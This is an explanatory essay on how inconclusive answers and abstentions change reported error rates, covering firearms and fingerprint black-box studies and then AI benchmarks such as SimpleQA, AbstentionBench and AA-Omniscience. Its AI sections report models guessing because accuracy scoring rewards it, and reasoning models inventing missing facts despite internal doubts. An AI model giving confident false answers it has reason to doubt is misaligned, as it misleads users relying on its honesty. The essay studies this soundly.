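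A version of this flaw appears in a common way of ranking language models, which is to show a judge, often another language model, two answers to the same question and ask which is better. If the judge can't answer "neither", a wrong answer wins whenever both are wrong. Suppose two models each answer 60 percent of questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both will be wrong on 16 percent of the questions and both right on 36 percent, so in 52 percent of the contests the winner is no more correct than the loser. This does little harm if the only aim is to find out which model people prefer. But two models that are right a tenth of the time would produce a ranking that looks just as certain, with no sign that both are usually wrong.

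Letting the judge reject an answer helps only if the judge uses that option. Chandak and colleagues also had models mark single answers as right or wrong without seeing the reference answer. For two of the strongest judges, DeepSeek V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini, more than 80 percent of the marking errors came from accepting wrong answers.

### When a closed test is the right one

The firearms subcommittee gave a good example of a closed set that matches the real task. Several police officers fire their guns at a scene, each admits it, and the examiner must work out whose bullet is whose. The laboratory has the right gun for every bullet, and the examiner can legitimately use one match to deduce another, as in the test. An error rate from a closed-set study may fit that case better than the Ames figure. It does not fit a case in which somebody else may also have fired, or the more usual case of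 one suspect's gun.

Some AI tasks are closed in the same sense. "Spam" and "not spam" cover every email between them. A program that reads the digits on a printed form has ten possible answers, as long as the boxes contain only digits. A six-option test is fair for a customer-service system that must send each message to one of six departments, provided that one department handles everything that belongs nowhere else. In each case the options cover everything the system will meet in use, without the test designers having to add the right answer.

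Multiple-choice benchmarks rarely resemble ordinary use, since few people give a chatbot four possible answers with their question. They do have the advantage that nobody can dispute the marking. Chandak and colleagues did not study whether a model could fool the matching program, for instance by giving a vague answer or several answers at once. They suggest reporting multiple-choice scores alongside answer-matching scores for now, so that readers will be suspicious of a model that does well only under answer matching.

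## How inconclusive answers change a forensic error rate

In the 2014 Ames Laboratory study, 735 of the 2,178 answers on different-source pairs were inconclusive. Baldwin and colleagues did not count these as errors and reported a false positive rate of about 1 percent. Counting them as errors would have raised the rate to 35 percent.

### Four scoring rules

As before, *a*, *b* and *c* are the numbers of identifications, inconclusives and exclusions for same-source pairs, and *d*, *e* and *f* are the corresponding numbers for different-source pairs.

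| Inconclusives scored | False positive rate | 2014 Ames study | False negative rate | 2014 Ames study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As correct | d / (d + e + f) | 22/2,178 = 1.0% | c / (a + b + c) | 4/1,090 = 0.4% |
| Left out | d / (d + f) | 22/1,443 = 1.5% | c / (a + c) | 4/1,079 = 0.4% |
| As half an error | (d + e/2) / (d + e + f) | 389.5/2,178 = 17.9% | (c + b/2) / (a + b + c) | 9.5/1,090 = 0.9% |
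| As errors | (d + e) / (d + e + f) | 757/2,178 = 34.8% | (b + c) / (a + b + c) | 15/1,090 = 1.4% |

Virtually all firearms studies score inconclusives as correct, according to Dorfman and Valliant (2022), in *Inconclusives, errors, and error rates in forensic firearms analysis*. Under this rule, an inconclusive never adds an error but still adds to the number of answers, so it dilutes the errors. The size of the effect depends on coverage, the share of items on which an examiner gives a definite answer:

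d / (d + e + f) = d / (d + f) × coverage

Examiners in the Ames study gave conclusive answers on 66 percent of the different-source pairs, so a false positive rate of 1.5 percent among conclusive answers becomes 1.0 percent among all pairs. Suppose an examiner wrongly identifies two of 100 different-source pairs and excludes the other 98. If the examiner had instead called a random half of the pairs inconclusive, the expected number of false positives would be one, and the rate among all 100 pairs would fall from 2 percent to 1 percent without any gain in skill.

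Leaving out the inconclusives gives an error rate of 2 percent both times. But examiners don't decline at random, and one who declines to judge the hardest pairs lowers this rate too. Scoring inconclusives as errors removes the reward for declining, but it penalizes an examiner who admits to being unsure as much as one who names the wrong gun. An examiner who knew this rule applied would do better to guess.

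Luby and Kadane (2025), in *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, present half credit as a possible compromise. It gives the error rate one would expect if the examiner had tossed a coin on every inconclusive pair. (Their half-credit figures for the 2011 fingerprint study, 14 percent on different-source pairs and 37 percent on same-source pairs, don't follow from the formula. It gives about 10 and 31 percent.)

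The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces the same problem when a medical test gives a borderline result. As Cuellar, Vanderplas and colleagues (2024) explain in *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons*, the agency considers it inappropriate to discard such results. It recommends calculating the error rates twice, once counting every unclear result as positive and once as negative. For firearms, that means counting all inconclusives first as identifications and then as exclusions.

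| 2014 Ames study | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| All inconclusives become identifications | 34.8% | 0.4% |
| All inconclusives become exclusions | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Each column gives a lower and an upper bound, but counting inconclusives the same way for every pair gives the low figure in one column and the high figure in the other. The usual way of reporting results combines the two low figures, 1.0 and 0.4 percent. It treats an inconclusive as an exclusion when the guns differ and as an identification when they are the same, which no examiner could do without knowing the answer. In this study the two bounds for false negatives are close, because examiners were hardly ever inconclusive on same-source pairs.

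Researchers can calculate these rates only if they know whether each inconclusive answer was for a same-source or a different-source pair. Dorfman and Valliant describe an unpublished 2012 study by Knapp and Garvin, in which many examiners assumed that the set was closed when it was open. The examiners made 21 false identifications and 32 correct exclusions. They also gave 60 inconclusive answers, which the presented results did not break down by type of pair. The false positive rate is 40 percent without the inconclusives, but if they are scored as correct, it could be anywhere between 19 and 40 percent, depending on how many were for different-source pairs.

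### The FBI/Ames study

The choice of rule matters even more in a later, larger study by the FBI and the Ames Laboratory, reported in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022). The participants were 173 volunteers from 41 states, none of them from the FBI, with a median of nine years' experience. Each packet held 15 sets of bullets and 15 sets of cartridge cases. Each set had two known items fired from a single pistol and one questioned item fired from either that pistol or another of the same make and model. The share of same-source sets varied from 20 to 46 percent, so examiners could not exploit a fixed split like the one in the 2014 packets.

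The researchers made the comparisons hard on purpose. Most of the pistols had barrels and slides made consecutively or in close sequence. The ammunition had steel cartridge cases, which take marks less readily than brass. Examiners worked without their laboratory's usual checks. They could choose from three grades of inconclusive: A when the marks agreed to some extent, B when they indicated neither agreement nor disagreement, and C when they disagreed to some extent.

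| | Identification | Inconclusive A | Inconclusive B | Inconclusive C | Elimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullets, same-source | 1,076 | 127 | 125 | 36 | 41 |
| Bullets, different-source | 20 | 268 | 848 | 745 | 961 |
| Cartridge cases, same-source | 1,056 | 177 | 140 | 22 | 25 |
| Cartridge cases, different-source | 26 | 177 | 637 | 620 | 1,375 |

As in the 2014 study, a minority of examiners made all the errors. Ten people made the 20 false identifications of bullets, and 18 made the 26 false identifications of cartridge cases. About four fifths of the participants made no error of either kind on bullets, and the same was true of cartridge cases. (The rates that Monson and colleagues put first, 0.66 percent for bullets and 0.93 percent for cartridge cases, come from a statistical model that gives each examiner a separate error rate. The rates below are simple proportions.)

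| Inconclusives scored | False positives, bullets | False positives, cartridge cases | False negatives, bullets | False negatives, cartridge cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As correct | 0.70% | 0.92% | 2.9% | 1.8% |
| Left out | 2.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 2.3% |
| As half an error | 33% | 26% | 13% | 14% |
| As errors | 66.2% | 51.5% | 23.4% | 25.6% |

The FDA's procedure therefore gives a false positive rate for cartridge cases of between 0.92 and 51.5 percent. (Cuellar and colleagues print 51.4, but the counts give 1,460 out of 2,835.) A range that wide is almost useless as an estimate, and its upper end assumes that every unsure examiner would have named the wrong gun. That seems unlikely, because only 177 of the 1,434 inconclusives on different-source cartridge cases leaned towards identification. Examiners made or leaned towards a false identification on 7 percent of different-source cartridge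 case pairs and 10 percent of different-source bullet pairs. Nobody knows what the unsure examiners would have answered if forced to choose.

### Examiners who may not exclude

On different-source pairs, examiners gave more inconclusives than eliminations. Chumbley, Morris and colleagues (2021) quote some of the examiners' reasons in *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons*, an earlier account of the same study. One examiner felt sure that some items came from different guns but was "very hesitant" to eliminate them, because one shot or 5,000 might have been fired between the questioned item and the known samples.

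Examiners have a physical reason to hesitate before excluding a gun. Close agreement between the fine marks on two bullets is hard to explain unless one gun fired both. But marks from the same gun can also disagree, because they change with wear, dirt, corrosion and ammunition. An examiner who has the gun can fire more shots and see how much its marks vary. For this reason, some laboratories, including the FBI's, don't let examiners exclude a gun on fine marks alone unless they have access to a firearm. They may still exclude it on class characteristics.

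In the FBI/Ames study, examiners never saw the guns, and both items in a pair always came from the same make and model, so their class characteristics agreed. Examiners under a no-exclusion policy could not give the correct answer to a different-source pair, which was exclusion. They could only answer inconclusive or make a false identification. About 7 percent of the participants worked under such a policy.

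Luby and Kadane looked separately at the examiners who had made no eliminations based on fine marks. Their false positive rate on bullets was 0.4 percent when inconclusives were scored as correct. It rose to 100 percent when inconclusives were left out, because *f* was zero and *d* / (*d* + 0) is 1 however few false identifications there are. Neither figure is a good measure of how well these examiners compare bullets.

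Formal policy explains only part of the pattern. In *Surveying practicing firearm examiners* (Scurich, Garrett and Thompson, 2022), the vast majority of the 79 examiners surveyed worked in laboratories that permit eliminations when class characteristics agree. *Implications of the Bullet Black Box Study* (Bullet Black Box Working Group, 2025) reports that in a 2024 study of bullets, 18 of 49 participants never excluded a pair from the same make and model, although their agencies allowed it.

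Personal or local habit also had a large effect on the 2014 figures. Of the 218 examiners, 45 called all ten of their different-source sets inconclusive, while 96 called none inconclusive. The 45 account for 450 of the 735 inconclusives. Without those examiners, the false positive rate would be 1.3 percent with inconclusives scored as correct and 18 percent, rather than 35, with inconclusives scored as errors. Baldwin and colleagues also found that the 96 used "elimination" for any pair without enough agreement for an identification. Some of the study's correct exclusions may therefore reflect no more confidence than another examiner's inconclusive.

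### Is an inconclusive answer an error?

The psychologists Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich argued in 2020 that some inconclusives are errors. In Dorfman and Valliant's account of the argument, each pair of bullets either carries enough marks to settle the question or doesn't. An examiner who answers "inconclusive" when there are enough marks has missed something. When there are too few, "inconclusive" is the only right answer, and an identification is a mistake even if it happens to be true. Unless the researchers have established which pairs are which, nobody can tell how many inconclusives were errors, and the true error rate could lie anywhere between the two extremes. Dorfman and Valliant add that a court should worry about the upper end, because it needs proof that the rate is low.

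Dror and Scurich suggested sorting the pairs by asking a panel of experts beforehand or by going with the majority of the examiners in the study. Biedermann and Kotsoglou answered that these remedies "only compound and shift the problem". They and others question whether there is any truth about a pair of bullets besides which gun fired each one. Monson and colleagues object that the verdict would depend on who sat on the panel and how cautious its members were. They point to a palm print study with 226 examiners, in which an identification contradicted a consensus for exclusion 45 times, and the consensus was wrong in 36 of those cases.

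This result is a stronger argument against using a consensus in casework than in research, because researchers in a black-box study know the true source and can discard any pair on which the majority was wrong. The remaining majority answers would still not quite be an answer key, because a majority can guess correctly when the evidence doesn't justify a conclusion.

Dorfman and Valliant try to show that whether two bullets can support a conclusion could be an objective fact. They imagine a machine that scores how closely the marks on the bullets agree, with higher scores meaning closer agreement. After testing many guns of one type, researchers would know how often each score occurs for bullets from the same gun and for bullets from different guns. The ratio of these two frequencies is the likelihood ratio. In their invented example, a score of 0.8 is about 4,000 times as common for the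 same gun, and a score of 0.275 is about 3,000 times as common for different guns. Around 0.535, the two are equally common. If everyone agreed that a ratio below 8 in either direction is too weak to support a conclusion, the inconclusive zone would run from 0.46 to 0.61. An examiner who answered "inconclusive" at 0.30 would be wrong, and so would one who made an identification at 0.55.

The example seems to meet the objection in principle, though someone still has to choose the 8. It doesn't help with existing studies, which had no such machine.

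Monson and colleagues defend the opposite view, that an inconclusive is never an error, with two arguments drawn from Biedermann's work. One is that an error is a statement that conflicts with the truth, and an examiner who answers "inconclusive" makes no claim about which gun fired the bullet. The psychologist Hal Arkes and the legal scholar Jonathan Koehler also deny that inconclusives are errors, and would leave them out of the error rate.

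The other argument comes from decision theory. Suppose a false identification does 100 units of harm, a false exclusion 10 and an inconclusive 2, and let *p* be the probability that the bullets came from the same gun. The expected harm is then 100(1 − *p*) for an identification and 10*p* for an exclusion. Both exceed 2 when *p* is between 0.2 and 0.98, so an examiner who is 95 percent sure of a match should answer "inconclusive".

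Inconclusive answers can therefore be sensible, but they aren't always. At *p* = 0.05, an exclusion has an expected loss of 0.5, and answering "inconclusive" has four times that. Decision theory supports something like Dror and Scurich's division into good and bad inconclusives, with the boundary depending on the losses assigned to each outcome.

The argument about meaning has a weakness as well. "Inconclusive" may assert nothing about the source, but it isn't neutral evidence. In the 2014 Ames study, examiners gave this answer on 34 percent of different-source pairs and 1 percent of same-source pairs. Guyll and colleagues (2023), who tested 228 examiners for *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, also found inconclusives more often on different-source pairs and concluded that they point towards innocence. A defendant loses something when the examiner reports "inconclusive" instead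 of an exclusion, and some critics say that prosecutors present such results as evidence of guilt. (Fingerprints show the reverse pattern. In the 2011 study, counting "no value" answers as well, examiners were 2.2 times as likely to give no conclusion on a same-source pair.)

Dorfman and Valliant also worry that examiners may behave differently in a study than at work. They accept that most inconclusives in casework reflect the limits of the evidence. But an examiner who knows that researchers are counting errors may answer "inconclusive" on a pair that they would have called an identification, perhaps falsely, in a real case.

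The evidence is mixed on whether examiners answer "inconclusive" more often in studies than in casework. Examiners surveyed by Scurich and colleagues reported inconclusives in a median of 20 percent of their casework, while in the FBI/Ames study 42 percent of all cartridge-case answers and 51 percent of all bullet answers were inconclusive. But the study used guns that made comparisons difficult, and two thirds of its pairs were different-source. If four fifths of the cartridge-case pairs had been same-source, and examiners had answered "inconclusive" at the same rate for each type of pair, about 29 percent of the cartridge-case answers would have been inconclusive.

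Houston's forensic laboratory slips made-up cases into its examiners' ordinary work. Neuman and colleagues (2022) report in *Blind testing in firearms* that the examiners were inconclusive on 74 percent of the comparisons that should have ended in an elimination and 31 percent of those that should have ended in an identification. Because the examiners didn't know they were being tested, caution under observation can't fully explain the high inconclusive rates in studies, although results from a single laboratory may reflect its own habits.

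In their review, Hofmann, Carriquiry and VanderPlas (2020) try to accommodate both sides by counting two kinds of error. Inconclusives don't count towards *examiner error*, because professional guidelines permit them. They do count towards *process error*, whatever their cause, because the bullets came either from one gun or from two and the examination failed to determine which. CSAFE, the American research centre whose members led the review, reports that process errors were more common than examiner errors. The reviewers also found that inconclusive rates differ between regions with different training and reporting customs, so two studies can report different rates for equally skilled examiners.

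Process error helps a police force estimate how often an examination will settle a question, but it is much less useful to a juror who has heard an identification and wants to know whether it is wrong.

Swofford and colleagues (2024) replace the question of correctness with two others: whether the examiner followed the method (conformance), and how well the method distinguishes same-source from different-source pairs (performance). An inconclusive is appropriate only if the method called for it. The Bullet Black Box Working Group, which includes Swofford and many practising examiners, takes a similar view. If one examiner identifies and another excludes, one of them must be wrong, but if the second is inconclusive, they disagree about whether the marks are sufficient, and the group thinks it too simple to call either answer an error.

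Checking conformance is sensible, but the method has to specify when to answer "inconclusive". Firearms examiners have no such rule beyond "sufficient agreement" and its counterpart for exclusions. Cuellar and colleagues quote a 2023 paper in which the 2014 Ames study's researchers concluded that the profession's categories don't have "consistent, meaningful interpretations". An examiner who follows a no-exclusion policy also conforms perfectly but never gets a same-model, different-source pair right.

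### Two pairs to try the rules on

Luby and Kadane suggest comparing two items. Every examiner answers "inconclusive" on the first, perhaps because the bullet is badly crushed. On the second, every examiner reaches the correct conclusion except one, who answers "inconclusive".

| View of inconclusives | Nobody can resolve the pair | Everyone else resolves the pair correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Never errors | No error | No error |
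| Potential errors | Correct | Error |
| Process errors | Process error | Process error |
| Judged by the method | Appropriate | Inappropriate if the written criteria call for a conclusion |

Most people would probably want to treat the two answers differently. That isn't possible if inconclusives are never counted as errors, or if they are always counted as process errors. Treating them as potential errors or judging them by the method gives more natural verdicts, but the first approach requires an answer key that existing studies lack, and the second requires criteria that the profession hasn't written.

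### Dividing inconclusives between examiners and items

Luby and Kadane estimate what share of a study's inconclusive answers is due to differences between examiners and count only that share as failures, so they don't have to judge each answer individually.

In their illustration, eight examiners each judge four items, and eight of the 32 answers are inconclusive. In Case I, two examiners answer "inconclusive" every time and the other six never do. Every item then has an inconclusive rate of 25 percent, while the examiners' rates are either 0 or 100 percent. In Case II, all eight examiners answer "inconclusive" on the same item and on no other, so each examiner has a rate of 25 percent and only the items differ.

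To turn this into a number, they calculate each examiner's inconclusive rate and the variance of those rates, which measures how widely they are spread. They do the same for the items. The share attributed to examiners is

*r* = examiner variance / (examiner variance + item variance)

which is 1 in Case I and 0 in Case II. The failure rate on different-source pairs is then (*d* + *re*) / (*d* + *e* + *f*). If *r* is 0, this is the rate with inconclusives scored as correct, and if *r* is 1, it is the rate with all of them scored as errors. If all 32 comparisons were different-source and nobody made a false identification, the failure rate would be 25 percent in Case I and zero in Case II.

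The method also works when some inconclusives are due to the examiners and others to the items. If four unreadable items are added to Case I and all eight examiners call them inconclusive, there are 40 inconclusives in 64 answers, and *r* falls to 0.25. The method then attributes ten of the 40 to the examiners, which is close to the eight that the two cautious examiners gave on readable items.

In real studies, examiners see different items, and some see very few. In the FBI/Ames study, an examiner compared about eight same-source bullet sets on average. With so few, chance alone would produce a variance of about 0.02 in the examiners' inconclusive rates, roughly half the observed 0.036. Luby and Kadane therefore also fitted a model from educational testing. It gives each examiner a tendency θ to reach a conclusion and each item a tendency ζ to allow one, and sets the probability of a definite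 answer at 1 / (1 + e^−(θ + ζ)). They then calculated *r* from the variances of θ and ζ, as if every examiner had seen every item.

| | Reported error rate | Share of inconclusives attributed to examiners | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints (2011), same-source | 7.5% | 7% | 10.6% |
| Fingerprints (2011), different-source | 0.1% | 20% | 4.2% |
| Bullets (FBI/Ames), same-source | 3.6% | 37% | 11.6% |
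| Bullets (FBI/Ames), different-source | 0.8% | 87% | 50.7% |

The failure rate is about 40 times the reported error rate on different-source fingerprints and about 60 times on different-source bullets. The bullet figures cover only examiners who made at least one elimination on fine marks, since Luby and Kadane set aside those who never did. Even the remaining firearms examiners disagreed widely about when to eliminate a gun, whereas fingerprint examiners mostly agreed about which prints were too poor to judge.

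The 50.7 percent failure rate for bullets means that on about half of the different-source pairs, examiners failed to exclude the gun for reasons that have more to do with the examiners than with the bullets. False identifications contribute less than one percentage point, and inconclusive answers account for the rest. Luby and Kadane say that a failure rate is not a false positive rate, so a lawyer would be badly wrong to tell a jury that firearms examiners match the wrong gun half the time.

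The method measures disagreement between examiners, which is not always the same as fault. If six of the eight examiners in Case I always answered "inconclusive" and two never did, *r* would still be 1, whether the six were too cautious or the two too bold. If every laboratory adopted a no-exclusion policy, all examiners would answer "inconclusive" on every same-model, different-source pair. Both variances would then be zero, and *r* would be undefined. The examiners who made no eliminations come close to this case. The simple calculation gives them a failure rate of 26 percent on different-source bullets, while the model gives 99.5 percent.

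Luby and Kadane also treated "no value" answers inconsistently in the fingerprint figures, counting them as inconclusives when estimating *r* but leaving them out of the rates they applied it to. Latents that nobody considers usable make the items differ more, so counting them probably lowers the share attributed to examiners.

Luby and Kadane also distrust the reported rates because one false positive in a thousand seems implausibly low to them for any human judgement. They compare it with image CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, which people get wrong about 7 percent of the time. But a person solving a CAPTCHA has to give an answer, while a forensic examiner can answer "inconclusive" when in doubt. Examiners can reach a much lower error rate by giving many inconclusive answers, and they did give many in the studies.

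This analysis requires a record of each examiner's answer on each item, not just totals. Most black-box studies haven't published this response-level data.

### Three denominators

*Accuracy and Reproducibility of Bullet Comparison Decisions by Forensic Examiners* (Hicklin, Parks and colleagues, 2024) reports each rate with three denominators. In the study, 49 examiners made 3,156 comparisons, some with damaged bullets. PRES includes every presentation of an item, even if the examiner judged the bullet to be of no value. COMP includes every comparison, so it omits the "no value" answers. CALLS includes only identifications and exclusions. In an error rate, using PRES or COMP has the same effect as scoring inconclusives as correct, while CALLS leaves them out.

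The 2022 fingerprint study shows how much the denominator can matter, because its examiners judged many latents to be of no value. These are the rates for its same-source pairs:

| Denominator | Identifications (correct) | Exclusions (false negatives) |
|---|---|---|
| PRES: all presentations | 63% | 4.2% |
| COMP: all comparisons | 74% | 5.0% |
| CALLS: definite conclusions only | 94% | 6.3% |

Examiners found the match in 63 percent of the pairs they received, and 94 percent of their definite conclusions were right. A reader who saw only the first figure would get a very different impression of fingerprint examination from one who saw only the second.

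The working group asks anyone who cites a rate from the bullet study to name the denominator, along with the type of gun, the ammunition and the condition of the bullets. The gun, ammunition and bullet condition all affected how often examiners gave inconclusive answers. For example, bullets from Glock pistols with polygonal rifling produced far more inconclusive and "no value" answers than bullets from conventionally rifled guns. Hicklin and colleagues advise against quoting any overall rate from their study.

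The group also warns against ranking examiners by errors alone. Most participants who made no errors gave fewer correct conclusions and more inconclusive answers than average. The group calls these participants "more accurate but less effective".

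## How abstentions and refusals are scored in AI tests

Firearms studies nearly always count an inconclusive answer as correct, which rewards caution. Most tests of language models instead give "I don't know" a zero, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can't lower a model's score.

### When it pays to guess

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0 and an abstention earns *t* points, where *t* is from 0 to 1. If a model has probability *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is *p*, so it should answer only when *p* is greater than *t*. An ordinary benchmark sets *t* at 0, so the model should answer whenever it has any chance of being right. Half credit for abstaining sets *t* at 0.5. The forensic rule sets *t* at 1, so even an answer that is certain to be right can't score higher than an inconclusive.

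Exams usually put the same rule in the form of a penalty: 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a blank and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer. The expected score from answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only when *p* is above *t*.

| Answer only if more confident than | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score of a blind guess among four options |
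|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | +0.25 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.5 |
| 75% | 3 | −2 |
| 90% | 9 | −6.5 |

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that older versions of the American SAT and several Indian entrance exams have used penalties of this kind for wrong answers. The exam boards print the rule in the instructions, so students know when a guess is worthwhile.

One penalty is enough for factual questions, where all wrong answers may be about equally harmful. A spam filter needs two penalties, just as a firearms examiner has to weigh false identifications and false exclusions differently. If the penalty is 9 points for losing a real message and 1 point for letting an advertisement through, the filter should leave the decision to the user when the probability of spam is between 50 and 90 percent.

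If a test leaves abstentions out of the count, there is no fixed confidence level at which answering and abstaining score equally well. A system lowers the error rate among its remaining answers whenever it declines an item on which its risk of error is above its current average. It could keep doing this until it answered only the question it was least likely to get wrong.

### Two systems that answer different numbers of questions

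System A answers all 1,000 items in a test and gets 80 wrong. System B answers 600, gets 12 wrong and abstains on the other 400. The four forensic scoring rules give these error rates:

| Abstentions scored | System A | System B | Lower error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| As correct | 8.0% | 1.2% | B |
| Left out | 8.0% | 2.0% | B |
| As half an error | 8.0% | 21.2% | A |
| As errors | 8.0% | 41.2% | A |

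System A's rate never changes, because it has no abstentions to score. B's rate varies by a factor of 34.

When wrong answers are penalized, the ranking depends on the size of the penalty. A gave 920 right answers and 80 wrong ones, while B gave 588 right and 12 wrong. If a right answer earns 1 point and an error loses 1, A leads by 840 to 576. If an error loses 9 points, B leads by 480 to 200. Their scores are equal at a penalty of about 4.9 points, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 83 percent. This is because A gave 400 more answers than B, 332 of them right and 68 wrong, so its extra answers were in effect 83 percent reliable. Someone who can use answers of that quality should prefer A.

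To compare how well the systems tell their good answers from their bad ones, a tester also needs each system's confidence in every answer. The tester keeps only the answers above some confidence cutoff and calculates the error rate among them. Repeating this for every cutoff gives a curve of error against coverage. Suppose 10 of A's 80 errors fall among its 600 most confident answers. At B's coverage of 60 percent, A's error rate would then be 1.7 percent, slightly better than B's 2 percent, and B's apparent advantage would have come only from answering fewer questions. If 30 of the errors fall there, A's rate is 5 percent and B is better at that coverage. If A's confidence were unrelated to whether its answers were right, those 600 answers would contain about 48 errors, and the error rate would stay at about 8 percent however many answers the tester dropped.

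Researchers call it selective prediction when a model can decline to answer. *When AI Should Not Decide* (Alsayed, 2026) traces the idea to C. K. Chow, who formalised the trade-off between errors and rejected cases for pattern-recognition systems. Firearms researchers can't plot that trade-off as a curve when examiners have only three conclusions to choose from, although the graded inconclusives in the FBI/Ames study would supply a few points.

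### Does accuracy scoring keep models overconfident?

Hallucinations are plausible but false statements made by a language model. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmark scoring helps hallucinations persist. Most of the group worked at OpenAI, and they published the argument as a preprint titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

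Kalai and colleagues begin with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern a model could learn. For a simplified version of such facts, they prove that the rate of false answers after this stage is at least roughly the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training text. Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know. But developers choose among data, methods and versions partly by benchmark scores, and a version that abstains more usually scores lower.

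"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions give 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't help and 5 or 6 to a fair reply that contains factual errors, so an honest "I don't know" may score lower than a false answer.

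SimpleQA, published in 2024, is a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Its grader marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted, but developers often report only the percentage correct. Kalai and colleagues tested two small OpenAI models on it, first with the questions alone and then with an instruction to make their best guess because only correct answers earn credit.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
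|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, bare question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, bare question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

On the bare questions, o4-mini's accuracy is 4.6 percentage points higher than GPT-5-mini's, but its error rate is 56 percentage points higher. Deducting more than about 0.08 points per error would put GPT-5-mini first. GPT-5-mini also has the higher accuracy when the prompt makes clear that both models should guess. The usual accuracy score therefore ranked the models by their willingness to guess, and placed the less knowledgeable one first.

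Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in every question, as exam boards do, and adding questions written this way to the benchmarks that developers already care about. They tested how this would affect a developer's decision to adopt a simple safeguard, in which the model answers each question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. The scores below are out of 100, first without the safeguard and then with it.

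| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Accuracy, told to guess | Score with a stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

The safeguard lowers every model's score under ordinary accuracy scoring but raises it when the rule is stated. The results in the middle column are less impressive than they look, because the models there were told to guess, so abstaining couldn't help them. In that condition, the second step instead had each model pick the better of its two answers.

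The argument's arithmetic is hard to dispute, but there is less evidence for its causal claim that scoring is a main reason why hallucinations persist. The experiment shows that a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard, but not that any developer has rejected one for this reason. The same data suggest that incentives are only part of the problem. When Kalai and colleagues told the four models that they would lose 3 or 9 points for an error, all four abstained more, yet without the safeguard they still scored below zero, which is worse than if they had answered nothing. A model that overestimates its chance of being right can't follow the break-even rule even when it is told the penalty.

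Another objection, which Kalai and colleagues raise themselves, is that people who use a chatbot rarely tell it how confident it must be to answer, so a test with stated penalties is less like ordinary use than one without. A model could learn to be careful when a penalty is stated and keep bluffing otherwise. They also concede that scoring answers only as right, wrong or "no answer" leaves no place for a reply such as "I would guess 1850", which may be the most useful one.

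### Tests that count abstentions separately

Testing abstention properly requires knowing when it is the right response. Dror and Scurich's view of inconclusives is hard to apply because nobody has established which pairs of bullets can support a conclusion. AI researchers can often establish when abstaining is right, because they can make a question unanswerable by deleting the facts needed to answer it.

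In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) used this method for some of their questions. They collected 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones for comparison. Some of the unanswerable questions have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others depend on personal opinion or on events after the model's training. For three of the datasets, they took ordinary mathematics and science problems and removed everything before the final question. The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. A model that always abstained would have perfect recall, so they also measured precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, and found that it was generally high.

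Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of famous unknowns to nearly zero on a set of medical questions with missing details. Larger Llama models did no better than smaller ones. Models further trained to reason at length before answering abstained 24 percent less, on average, than the versions they came from. Their reasoning often included doubts, but they then invented the missing facts and gave a definite answer. A careful instruction helped, though Kirichenko and colleagues don't think it solves the problem. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models have internal signs that a problem can't be solved, but their answers don't state this.

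One result supports Kalai and colleagues fairly directly. In a series of models saved at successive stages of training, abstention got worse in the stage that rewards a model whenever its final answer matches a known one, which builds accuracy scoring into training. Training after the text-prediction stage still improved abstention overall, except on questions with missing context. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

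The measurements also contain errors. A small language model classified each reply as an abstention or not, and it agreed with human labels 88 percent of the time. If it misclassified abstentions and other replies at the same rate, a model that abstained on 10 percent of questions would appear to abstain on about 20 percent.

A test of only unanswerable questions has the opposite flaw to a closed set. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) includes a test of 100 questions that all call for abstention. Accuracy on it equals the abstention rate, so a program that always printed "I don't know" would score 100 percent. On the paper's mixed set of 50 items, the same instructions that prevented false answers also made two of the three models abstain on 10 percent of the answerable items.

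The most closely watched test of this kind is now AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. It asks factual questions in business, health, law, software and other fields, and models can't look anything up. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A wrong answer therefore loses as much as a right one gains, an abstention counts as zero, and answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50 percent likely to be right. Only three models scored above zero at launch, according to *AA-Omniscience* (2025). Grok 4 and GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy at 39 percent, but GPT-5 answered about 49 percent of the questions incorrectly.

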